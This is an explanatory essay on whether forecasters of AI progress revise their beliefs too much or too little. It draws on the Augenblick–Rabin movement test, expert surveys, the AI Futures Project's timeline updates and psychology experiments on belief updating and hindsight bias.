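The test can detect errors that a calibration check misses. Suppose a forecaster bases each election forecast on the latest poll alone. Candidates he gives a 75% chance may well win 75% of the time, which would make him perfectly calibrated. But his forecasts keep swinging without becoming more certain, because he ignores every earlier poll.

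### What geopolitical forecasters did

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates showed 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. The excess also persisted within individuals. Among people who made more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

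Careless reporting could produce the same result, since random errors always add movement. But to explain the whole 20%, a person who believed 50% would typically have to misreport by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. The organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so the figure may be higher than it would be among forecasters with more at stake.

Despite an apparent conflict, the result is compatible with the finding by Atanasov and his colleagues that geopolitical forecasters would have gained slightly from making each revision larger. A forecaster may move in the right direction by slightly too little each time and also add small random changes unrelated to the news. These changes largely cancel when many people's views are combined. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices for sports matches moved only about 5% more than they should have, and about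 1% more once Augenblick and Rabin excluded very small trades.

### What one short stream can show

Suppose a woman publishes four credences that AI will reach some milestone by 2030: 10%, 30%, 15% and 50%.

Movement = 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.35² = 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.1225 = 0.185

Uncertainty reduction = (0.10 × 0.90) − (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16

She has changed her mind a great deal and become less certain, but this is weak evidence that she reasons badly. The theorem is about average movement, and some streams of forecasts must move more than average. If the next news settles the question, her credence will move another 50 points, bringing total movement to 0.435, while uncertainty will have fallen by 0.09 from start to finish. For someone who makes no mistakes, total movement averages 0.09 and can't be negative, so it can reach 0.435 or more up to 21% of the time.

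For a stream of forecasts that starts at 10% and ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the chance of movement above 1.64 is at most 5%. The woman's movement is far below that. With many streams, researchers can use an ordinary statistical test of the average, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against it unless total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take about 16 streams like hers, on questions that don't all depend on the same news.

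No one can tell from a single stream of forecasts that the forecaster moved too little. A forecaster who climbs from 50% to 100% in a hundred half-point steps has movement of only 0.0025, compared with an uncertainty reduction of 0.25. But a careful forecaster would see a steady climb much like this half the time if the event will happen unless one particular thing goes wrong, and that thing has a small chance of going wrong each day.

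The movement test is also poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction, the pattern people most often notice in AI forecasts. Over four equal steps, a rise from 10% to 50% has more movement than uncertainty reduction, but a rise from 50% to 90% has less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 streams of forecasts, checking whether the average change was zero detected the error 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the movement test.

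### Why arrival dates are harder to judge

Forecasters of advanced AI usually publish a date rather than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, such as expected dates, there is some situation in which a person who updates perfectly would almost certainly produce it. Large swings in a forecaster's expected dates therefore don't prove, on their own, that the forecaster updated badly.

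Suppose a forecaster's expected date for human-level AI is 2060, and she thinks that each year there is a 1% chance of a discovery that would delay it by 200 years. To offset that chance, each year without the discovery must move her expected date about two years earlier. She has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without the discovery, and by then her expected date will be about 2040. She will have revised her forecast earlier ten times in a row without having made a mistake.

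A credence can't go below 0 or above 100%, which limits how far it can be revised. Dates have no such limits, so an observer needs to know the spread of the forecast to judge whether a revision is too large. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared changes in an expected value should add up, on average, to the fall in its variance. A forecaster whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of three years should expect squared changes totalling 9 by the time the answer is known, which is enough for one three-year revision. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the total is 900. A 13-year revision contributes 169, so it would be very surprising from the first forecaster but ordinary from the second.

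Most published dates are medians, which are even harder to judge because conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to them. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, the median date is always between 13 and 14 months away. Every month without the event moves the median date a month later, and the forecaster knows this in advance.

A median date that keeps moving earlier is a reason to look more closely at the forecasts, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational. The best way to check is to convert the dates into probabilities that the event will happen by a fixed year, which is possible if the forecaster has published more than one point on their probability curve.

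### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked in its surveys when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, according to figures thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. Fourteen months later, it was 2047, 13 years sooner, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

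A second question asked when machines could fully take over every occupation. That date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. It is still 69 years later than the date for every task, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks. This gap between two wordings in one survey is far larger than the 13 years by which the task date moved between surveys.

These shifts look much smaller when expressed as probabilities for a fixed date. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast for AI being able to do every task reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110 (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A straight line between those points gives about 56% for 2060, and a line based on the logarithm of the waiting time gives about 60%. The pooled forecast for 2060 was 50% in the 2022 survey, so the 13-year shift in the 50% date corresponds to a rise of perhaps 6 to 10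 percentage points.

The curve for occupations is so flat that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. By the same two methods, the 48-year shift corresponds to a rise of only 2 to 6 percentage points. Forecasters therefore probably changed their minds less about occupations, even though that date moved further.

Adamczewski recommends that people stop reporting a single median year and instead give two points on the curve, along with the range of opinion. He combined the two questions and took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the average, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with a quarter giving full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter giving it more than 60%.

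The wording stayed almost the same between 2022 and 2023, so it can't explain the change in forecasts. A change in respondents is a more plausible explanation. The 738 respondents in 2022 were all recent authors at two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. A separate survey in 2019 did change the definitions, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of that survey's data as not directly comparable.

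The team's FAQ reports that the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk, which suggests that the new respondents were not very different. But it also shows that the make-up of the sample can affect the forecast dates, because people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded less often than others and expected human-level machines sooner.

The forecasts for individual tasks are better evidence that experts really changed their minds. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, and the 2023 respondents gave earlier dates for most of them. It is unlikely that people from the new venues just happened to be more optimistic about nearly every task, although a general difference in outlook could have that effect.

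The record from 2016 to 2022 is harder to interpret, because a date that hardly moves in six years can still reflect a sizeable update. Researchers who thought the chance of success was the same every year should have moved their date six years later, since six years had passed without success. For them, moving it one year earlier is a large change. Respondents who expected the chance to rise over time should also have moved their date later, but by less than six years.

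However, Todd reports that the December 2024 survey's date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was about four years later. The answers came out only in September 2026, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Readers who took them for current opinion would have thought that researchers were ignoring almost two years of progress, when the researchers had replied before it happened.

### The AI Futures Project's medians

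The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts more often than any survey and explains each change. Its forecasts moved later during 2025, then moved earlier three times in 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
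| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | How much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone, reached when the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers.

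*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the April revision, which combined new measurements with a change in what Kokotajlo thought the milestone required. He shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

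A simple calculation shows how much each change contributed to his forecast. The 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours in April. To reach three working years, or about 6,000 hours, it would have to double 12 times, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Reaching one working year takes about 42 months at the new rate. So the faster growth saves 18 months and the lower requirement about six more. (The group's model allows growth to speed up, which gives earlier dates and makes the lower requirement matter less.)

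The lower requirement deserves more suspicion than the faster growth because it may count the same evidence twice. The time horizons of Opus 4.6 and other models had already led the group to assume faster growth. Opus 4.6's impressiveness is a separate reason to lower the requirement only to the extent that Kokotajlo learned something from it that its time horizon did not capture.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they felt somewhat more confident. They had added two methods to the one based on time horizons, and all three gave similar dates. One of the new methods uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every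 five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

The starting figure for uplift is very uncertain. METR's second trial of programmers implied only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add about a year to the forecast.

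The August post also gives 10th and 90th percentiles, which readers can use to judge the size of the revisions. Kokotajlo's range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both had moved their medians six to eight months earlier since April. Kokotajlo's credence in an Automated Coder by mid 2028 had risen from 50% to between 60 and 65%. Lifland's credence in one by mid 2030 had risen by only one or two points, because his probability was spread over many more years.

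The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high in November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

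Lifland's own revision looks extreme as a change in date but less so as a change in probability. A company that no longer needs human researchers presumably doesn't need human programmers either, so he must now give an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 more than a 50% chance. His August percentiles imply that he gave it roughly 20% then. A careful forecaster who starts at 20% has up to a 40% chance of reaching 50% at some point, so the rise alone doesn't suggest a mistake.

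Much of the revision depends on a single estimate, which is its weak point. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, and the group would have had much less reason to change its view. The post lists several other methods that give dates between mid 2027 and mid 2028, but some rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so they could share an error.

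### The same people nine months apart

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each member assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute used them to calculate that member's average level.

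| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely outcome was level 7 in 2025 and had risen to level 8 by 2026.

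Individual forecasts changed much more than the small shift in the averages suggests. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average squared change was therefore at least 0.26.

Their stated uncertainty gives a rough idea of how much movement to expect. In 2026, the experts gave on average 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If the remaining 30% went mainly to levels 6 and 7, the variance was about 1.3, so the squared changes in their forecasts should add up to about 1.3 by 2040. Nine months is about 5% of the period between the first survey and the end of 2040, so the expected share for those months is about 0.065. The members had moved at least four times that much. The true excess is probably larger, because the 1.3 includes disagreement between members as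 well as each person's own uncertainty.

The large changes in both directions are more likely to come from unsettled opinions than from new evidence. People may have no firm view on whether to choose level 8 or level 9, and partly make up a new answer each time. Evidence about AI may have arrived unusually fast in those nine months, which would justify more movement, but everyone saw much the same public news, and that does not easily explain why so many people moved up more than a level while so many others moved down more than a level. If people are partly making up their answers, the average change is better evidence than any one person's, because random changes tend to cancel in a large group.

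The upward shift in the average is consistent with a real response to nine months of progress, and neither new wording nor new respondents can explain it. However, people who left the panel between the two surveys might have revised their forecasts differently.

### Before and after o3

Most revisions follow months of mixed news, which makes it hard to tell what caused them. The cause is easier to examine in the AI Digest survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, because OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period.

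Before OpenAI announced o3, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) estimate in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3 scored 24% at an acceptable cost. The median forecast made before the announcement was for a score below 24% at the end of 2025, so o3 exceeded a full year's expected progress within weeks. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts for FrontierMath and generally higher ones for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research.

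How much to update depends on whether o3 started a faster trend or was a single jump. Suppose a forecaster had expected the odds of a correct answer to rise tenfold in a year, from 1:49 to 10:49, a score of 17%. If he kept that growth rate but started again from 24%, he would predict 76%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the odds only about doubled after o3. Much of the year's progress had come early, and a forecaster who raised the starting point but lowered the growth rate would have done best.

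Respondents also had reasons to discount the o3 figures. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's reported score of 71.7% came from taking the best of five attempts, according to Binksmith and colleagues, so it didn't count under the survey's rules and was too high a starting point for a forecast.

The early and late respondents were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Several well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, and their followers may have joined at particular times. But differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the large rise on FrontierMath, where o3 had already scored above the earlier median forecast.

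### Slow learning or faster progress

In most of these revisions, forecasters came to expect AI to advance faster or matter more. Todd found that nearly every group underestimated progress over the following 18 months. Forecasters may be updating too little, but the same pattern would appear if progress kept accelerating in ways that earlier evidence did not reveal, because even a perfect forecaster would then be repeatedly surprised.

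One way to separate the two explanations is to look at how surprising the cited evidence should have been, since a sluggish forecaster revises in response to things they could have predicted. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that new models had continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024. This could justify an update even though the fast growth was already known. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether the doubling time is four months or seven. Each new model on the faster trend makes the slower one less likely and moves the expected date earlier, while models that fell short would have moved it later. The April revision looks sluggish only if the earlier data had already shown which trend was right.

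The November evidence is different because the group had in effect given it a probability below 4%. This counts against the idea that the group was merely slow to accept what it already expected. The evidence fits real acceleration, but it also fits a model that was overconfident from the start. One such event can't show whether the model was wrong or the group was just unlucky, though it should lower the group's trust in the ranges it published in August.

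The group moved its dates later and then earlier, changing direction between 2025 and 2026. If it had only been slow to accept rapid progress, it would have moved them earlier every time. The reversal looks more like the behaviour of the geopolitical forecasters, who changed their minds more than their growing certainty justified. But it could also be a reasonable response to a disappointing year followed by an impressive one, and there are too few revisions to tell which explanation is right.

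More forecasters would not help much, because they all react to the same few developments. The AI Futures Project and the expert panel both follow METR's time horizons, and o3 influenced everyone who answered the AI Digest survey after December 2024. Augenblick and Rabin could measure a 20% excess in geopolitics because their volunteers had forecast 291 events, most of them largely unrelated. Forecasts of when AI will match people all concern something close to a single event.

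## Experiments on how people revise their beliefs

Published forecasts rarely show whether people react too much or too little to news about AI, because nobody knows exactly how strong each piece of news was as evidence. In an experiment, researchers can choose the strength of the evidence and compare people's answers with the ones Bayes' rule gives.

### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, used decks of cards to test how people revise their beliefs. A computer picked either a Green deck or a Purple deck, with equal chance. Both decks contained only Diamonds and Spades, and participants saw how many of each. The decks mirrored each other, so if 60% of the Green deck was Diamonds, 60% of the Purple deck was Spades. The computer then drew one card from the deck it had picked, and participants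 gave the percentage chance that the card came from each deck. In that example, a Diamond has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 = 1.5 in favour of Green, so the right answer is 60% for Green.

The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, measured by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The values ran from 0.02 to 3, which correspond to likelihood ratios from 1.02 to 20, and half of them were 0.5 or lower. The researchers chose the numbers of cards to match these values as closely as possible. They randomly varied the size of the decks (337 or 1,665 cards), which deck had more Diamonds, and the suit of the card.

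In March 2021, 552 people completed the experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and 500 of them passed an attention check. Each answered 12 one-card questions, about two thirds of them with mirrored decks. Everyone received $3, and five people picked at random also won $10 or $100. The rules made honest answers the best way to win the $100.

Participants reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. The switch came at an accuracy of about 0.64, where 64% of one deck is Diamonds and 64% of the other is Spades, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues fitted the answers with the formula

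perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies it to someone who starts at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio | Correct credence | Credence from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.4% |

Augenblick and colleagues think people shift their estimate of a piece of evidence's strength towards a typical value because they are unsure how strong it is. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and errors also shrank as people answered more questions. A reluctance to answer "50%" can't explain the overreaction, because 69 of 72 participants answered exactly 50% when they drew a card from decks with equal numbers of each suit, which gave them no evidence.

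Earlier experiments had mostly found that people update too little, but they had rarely tested weak evidence. A survey covered 21 papers with similar designs, and none used evidence with an accuracy below 0.6.

Participants also misjudged which evidence was worth paying for. In later rounds, they could buy up to three cards before seeing them. When the cards' accuracy was 0.55, most people bought at least one, even though it wasn't worth the 50 cents. When accuracy was 0.73, buying all three was best, but 81% bought fewer. Someone who follows AI in the same way would spend too much time on minor news and too little on the few tests that could settle a question.

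The researchers then looked for the same pattern where people had more money at stake. They used more than 20,000 sports events on Betfair and 22 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they relied on news usually being more informative as the outcome gets closer. Early in a match, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and late in a match they moved less. Option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired. In the sports markets, the switch from moving too much to moving too little came at a price change of about 12 percentage points.

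These markets are evidence that small rewards did not cause the result, but prices combine many traders' views and reflect their attitudes toward risk. Being close to the end of a match is also only a rough stand-in for strong evidence.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Amos Tversky and his former student Dale Griffin had already offered an explanation for both kinds of error in a paper of 1992. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarised it: people focus on how extreme the evidence is, which he and Griffin called its strength, and pay too little attention to its reliability, which they called its weight. The warmth of a letter of recommendation is its strength, and the credibility of the writer is its weight. (In the card experiment, by contrast, "strength" meant the likelihood ratio, which depends on both.)

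Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Four heads in five tosses and ten heads in 17 tosses both have three more heads than tails. Either result should therefore make an observer 77% confident that it is the 60% coin, although 80% heads looks far more impressive than 59%. Griffin and Tversky found that people were overconfident when a small sample had an extreme proportion and underconfident when a large sample had a moderate one.

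A video of a robot folding one shirt perfectly is like the five tosses, while a gain of a few points on a benchmark with thousands of questions is more like a very long series of tosses. If people judge AI as they judged the coins, they will update too much on the video and too little on the benchmark.

An earlier report by Tversky (1990), also called *Decision Under Conflict*, described a test with people instead of coins. Students who had never met interviewed each other for five minutes, then predicted how they and their partner would behave in a game where each player could cooperate or compete. They were 84% confident in their predictions about themselves and 83% confident in those about their partner. But they were right 81% of the time about themselves and only 68% about their partner. After five minutes, the students had formed a strong but inaccurate impression of their partner,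 and people could easily do the same with a newly released AI model.

The same report discusses how people neglect the alternative hypothesis. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Feeney, participants judged which of two cities a bomber had aimed at. When a bomb fell far from one city and even farther from the other, they were much less confident than they should have been that the nearer city was the target. Such a miss was improbable for either target, and they overlooked how much more improbable it was for the farther one. An AI result that seems improbable under every theory can lead to the same mistake. If its probability is 2% under one theory and 0.1% under another, it should multiply the odds in favor of the first by 20, even though it was improbable under both.

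### Inferring ability from passes and failures

Participants in the card experiment could calculate the likelihood ratio from the numbers on the screen, but someone who watches an AI system pass a test has to estimate it, and may base the estimate on what they know about people.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) answered 82% correctly, while people answered 67% correctly. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

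The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each problem, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first. On average, they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux measured updating by asking participants to predict ChatGPT's performance on one hard problem, showing them how it had done on a different problem, and asking for the prediction again. Participants raised their prediction more after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points according to the fitted slope. They also lowered their prediction about five points more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one.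 These differences were mistakes, because how hard a problem was for humans was uninformative about ChatGPT's performance.

The mistake was reasonable, because the assumption works well for people and participants had little else to go on. It also differs from reacting strongly when AI fails a task that experts were nearly sure it would pass, since those experts may have based their forecast on AI's past record. But the assumption would work no better for the models in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tended to be worse at skills that people found easier.

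In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 tasks to either a person or an AI and saw the results. People succeeded at 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded at 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. However, 34% of participants ended up giving the AI every task when it had a name and typed out its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Many people apparently inferred from the AI's success at hard tasks that it must also be better than people at easy ones, even though they could have learned otherwise from the results.

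A field experiment with 905 parents and expectant parents showed the opposite error. One group saw real mistakes by a parenting chatbot that a person might also make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. The other group saw real mistakes that were bizarre, such as answering the same question by recommending baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but the bizarre ones reduced people's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the group that saw bizarre mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group, although most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

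People don't generalise from every result, however. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. With randomly chosen pairs of questions from 79 tasks, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then searched for pairs that changed people's minds and collected 18,972 examples in total.

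A statistical model trained on these examples predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People who expect an AI model to be right should learn more from a wrong answer, so this gap isn't necessarily a bias.

Vafa and colleagues also compared these predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight language models. GPT-4 scored highest when they assumed that people would use a model if they were more than 50% sure of its answer, but lowest when they assumed a threshold of 99%. Its good answers had made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. The scores at the 99% threshold differed very little, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model.

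*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports another experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. However, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research in which people could often predict which images an AI would misclassify, although some of its mistakes still puzzled them.

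### Learning about one system across several tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people revise their view of an AI over a longer series of answers. The study had 240 human participants and a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had scripted. The AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order, and after each trial saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

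To work out how much each person should update, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who would barely move in either case is treating their prior as if it rested on many earlier observations. If the prior is worth n observations, the correct change after trial t is

(result − current estimate) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Participants moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as this formula requires.

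That is hard to reconcile with the card experiment, which would predict overreaction here because one answer out of ten is fairly weak evidence of a system's accuracy. One possible reason is that the evidence came in a series. When Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards at once, people gave each card less weight than they gave a card shown alone. The benchmark may also be wrong, because people may overstate how much a single imagined answer would change their minds.

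Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When their final estimate on one task was ten points higher, their starting estimate on the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think people should start afresh on an unrelated task. But someone who doesn't know how the researchers set the AI's accuracy has some reason to expect a system that is good at one task to be good at another. Ho and colleagues found that, for real AI models, a single capability score predicts many benchmark results fairly well. A carry-over of three points in ten may therefore be too large for these three tasks but not a mistake in general.

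### Hindsight bias

Even a person who judges new evidence well will update wrongly if they misremember what they used to believe. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975.

*Hindsight bias*, an introductory article, describes an experiment in which students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. They then gave the probability they would have assigned to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four groups were also told a supposed ending, a different one for each group, and a fifth was told none. Students told that the British had won gave that outcome an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those told no ending.

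Fischhoff then told people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. In a third experiment, he told people to answer the way others who didn't know the outcome would. The bias remained in both experiments. Fischhoff and Beyth add that people generally can't tell how much knowing an outcome has changed their judgement, so they can't subtract the effect.

Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts, including one from 2025, and a successful one with 890 participants. The wider literature gives more support. In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

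Even a modest bias can matter a great deal for results that had seemed nearly impossible. The earlier forecaster's model gave a pass a probability of 0.001, and after the pass he should have been 91% sure that his picture of the field was wrong. If he instead remembers the model giving the pass a 10% chance, and the other figures are unchanged, he will be only 10% sure. He will feel that the result roughly confirmed what he thought, and he will keep forecasts that he should have revised.

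Telling people about the bias or asking them to try harder does little to reduce it. Having them explain how the opposite result could have happened helps more. In a related experiment on confidence, people who wrote a reason why their answer might be wrong judged their chances of being right more accurately, while those who wrote a reason in its favour did not. Recording a forecast in advance is safer still, because the forecaster doesn't have to reconstruct the old credence from memory.

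### From paid volunteers to AI experts

The small rewards in these experiments are probably not a serious problem when applying the results to experts. Besides the evidence from betting and options markets, Dreyfuss and Raux cite experiments in which very large rewards hardly reduced people's errors in updating.

The participants were also mostly members of the public, which matters more. Those who did well on the reasoning test or had more practice made smaller errors with the cards, so experts might too. But the practice consisted of a dozen similar questions within a few minutes, and AI researchers see a famous open problem solved far less often. Experts may also be almost as likely as other people to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to wire a house long before it solved a famous mathematics problem.

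The largest difference between the experiment and the AI case is that participants knew the exact make-up of the decks, while experts disagree about how probable an AI result was on each hypothesis. If Augenblick and colleagues are right that uncertainty about the strength of evidence causes the errors, experts judging AI should make larger errors in both directions. The experiment can't confirm this. Its participants also always started at 50%, not at the very low credences that make an AI result seem impossible.

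With those reservations, the experiments suggest that people who follow AI react too much to daily demonstrations and too little to rare, decisive results. Suppose a woman gives a 30% chance to some claim about AI and then sees ten separate demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in its favour. Together they should raise her credence to 53%, but applying the card formula to each one would raise it to 65%. A single result with a ratio of 20 should raise it from 30% to 90%, but under the formula it would reach only 76%. If the daily demonstrations pointed in different directions, her overreactions would mostly cancel out, and her credence would fluctuate without moving far overall. The half-sized updates that Biswas and colleagues found count against the suggestion that people overreact to daily demonstrations, at least when evidence about one system arrives in a steady series.

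Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis properly on people who forecast AI progress. Before a scheduled event such as the mathematical olympiad, researchers could ask a panel of forecasters how likely a broader claim is to be true. They could also ask how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. After the event, they could compare the change in each person's log odds on the claim with the change implied by that person's earlier answers.

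Such a test could easily produce the expected pattern by accident. If forecasters estimate likelihood ratios carelessly, some evidence they rate as weak will be stronger than they said, and some they rate as very strong will be weaker. Even people who update correctly on their true opinions would then seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for each ratio twice, several days apart, and using one answer to sort the evidence into weak and strong and the other to calculate the correct update.

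## How observers explained surprising results afterwards

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a similar test on political experts, which he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them beforehand how likely certain events were if their own view of a country was correct, and how likely they were if the main rival view was correct. Experts whose view had predicted events well later changed their minds by roughly the right amount, but those whose view had predicted badly changed theirs much less than they should have, and some didn't change them at all.

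Tetlock also asked the experts to explain what had happened. Those who had been wrong were more likely to accept explanations that left their original view intact, and people who relied on them updated less. He listed seven of these defences, four of which are common in arguments about AI.

Some experts said they had been almost right. Specialists who had expected the Soviet Union to survive pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly worked. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this as a miss, but Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had already come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with.

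Others said that only the timing was off. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous list of failed forecasts, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. A missed deadline should still lower confidence in the theory behind a forecast, even if a defender can say that the forecasters were right about everything except the date. Suppose a man is 50% confident in a theory under which the deadline had an 80% chance of being met, and under the rival theory the chance was 10%. Missing the deadline multiplies the odds on his theory by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, so his confidence should fall to 18%.

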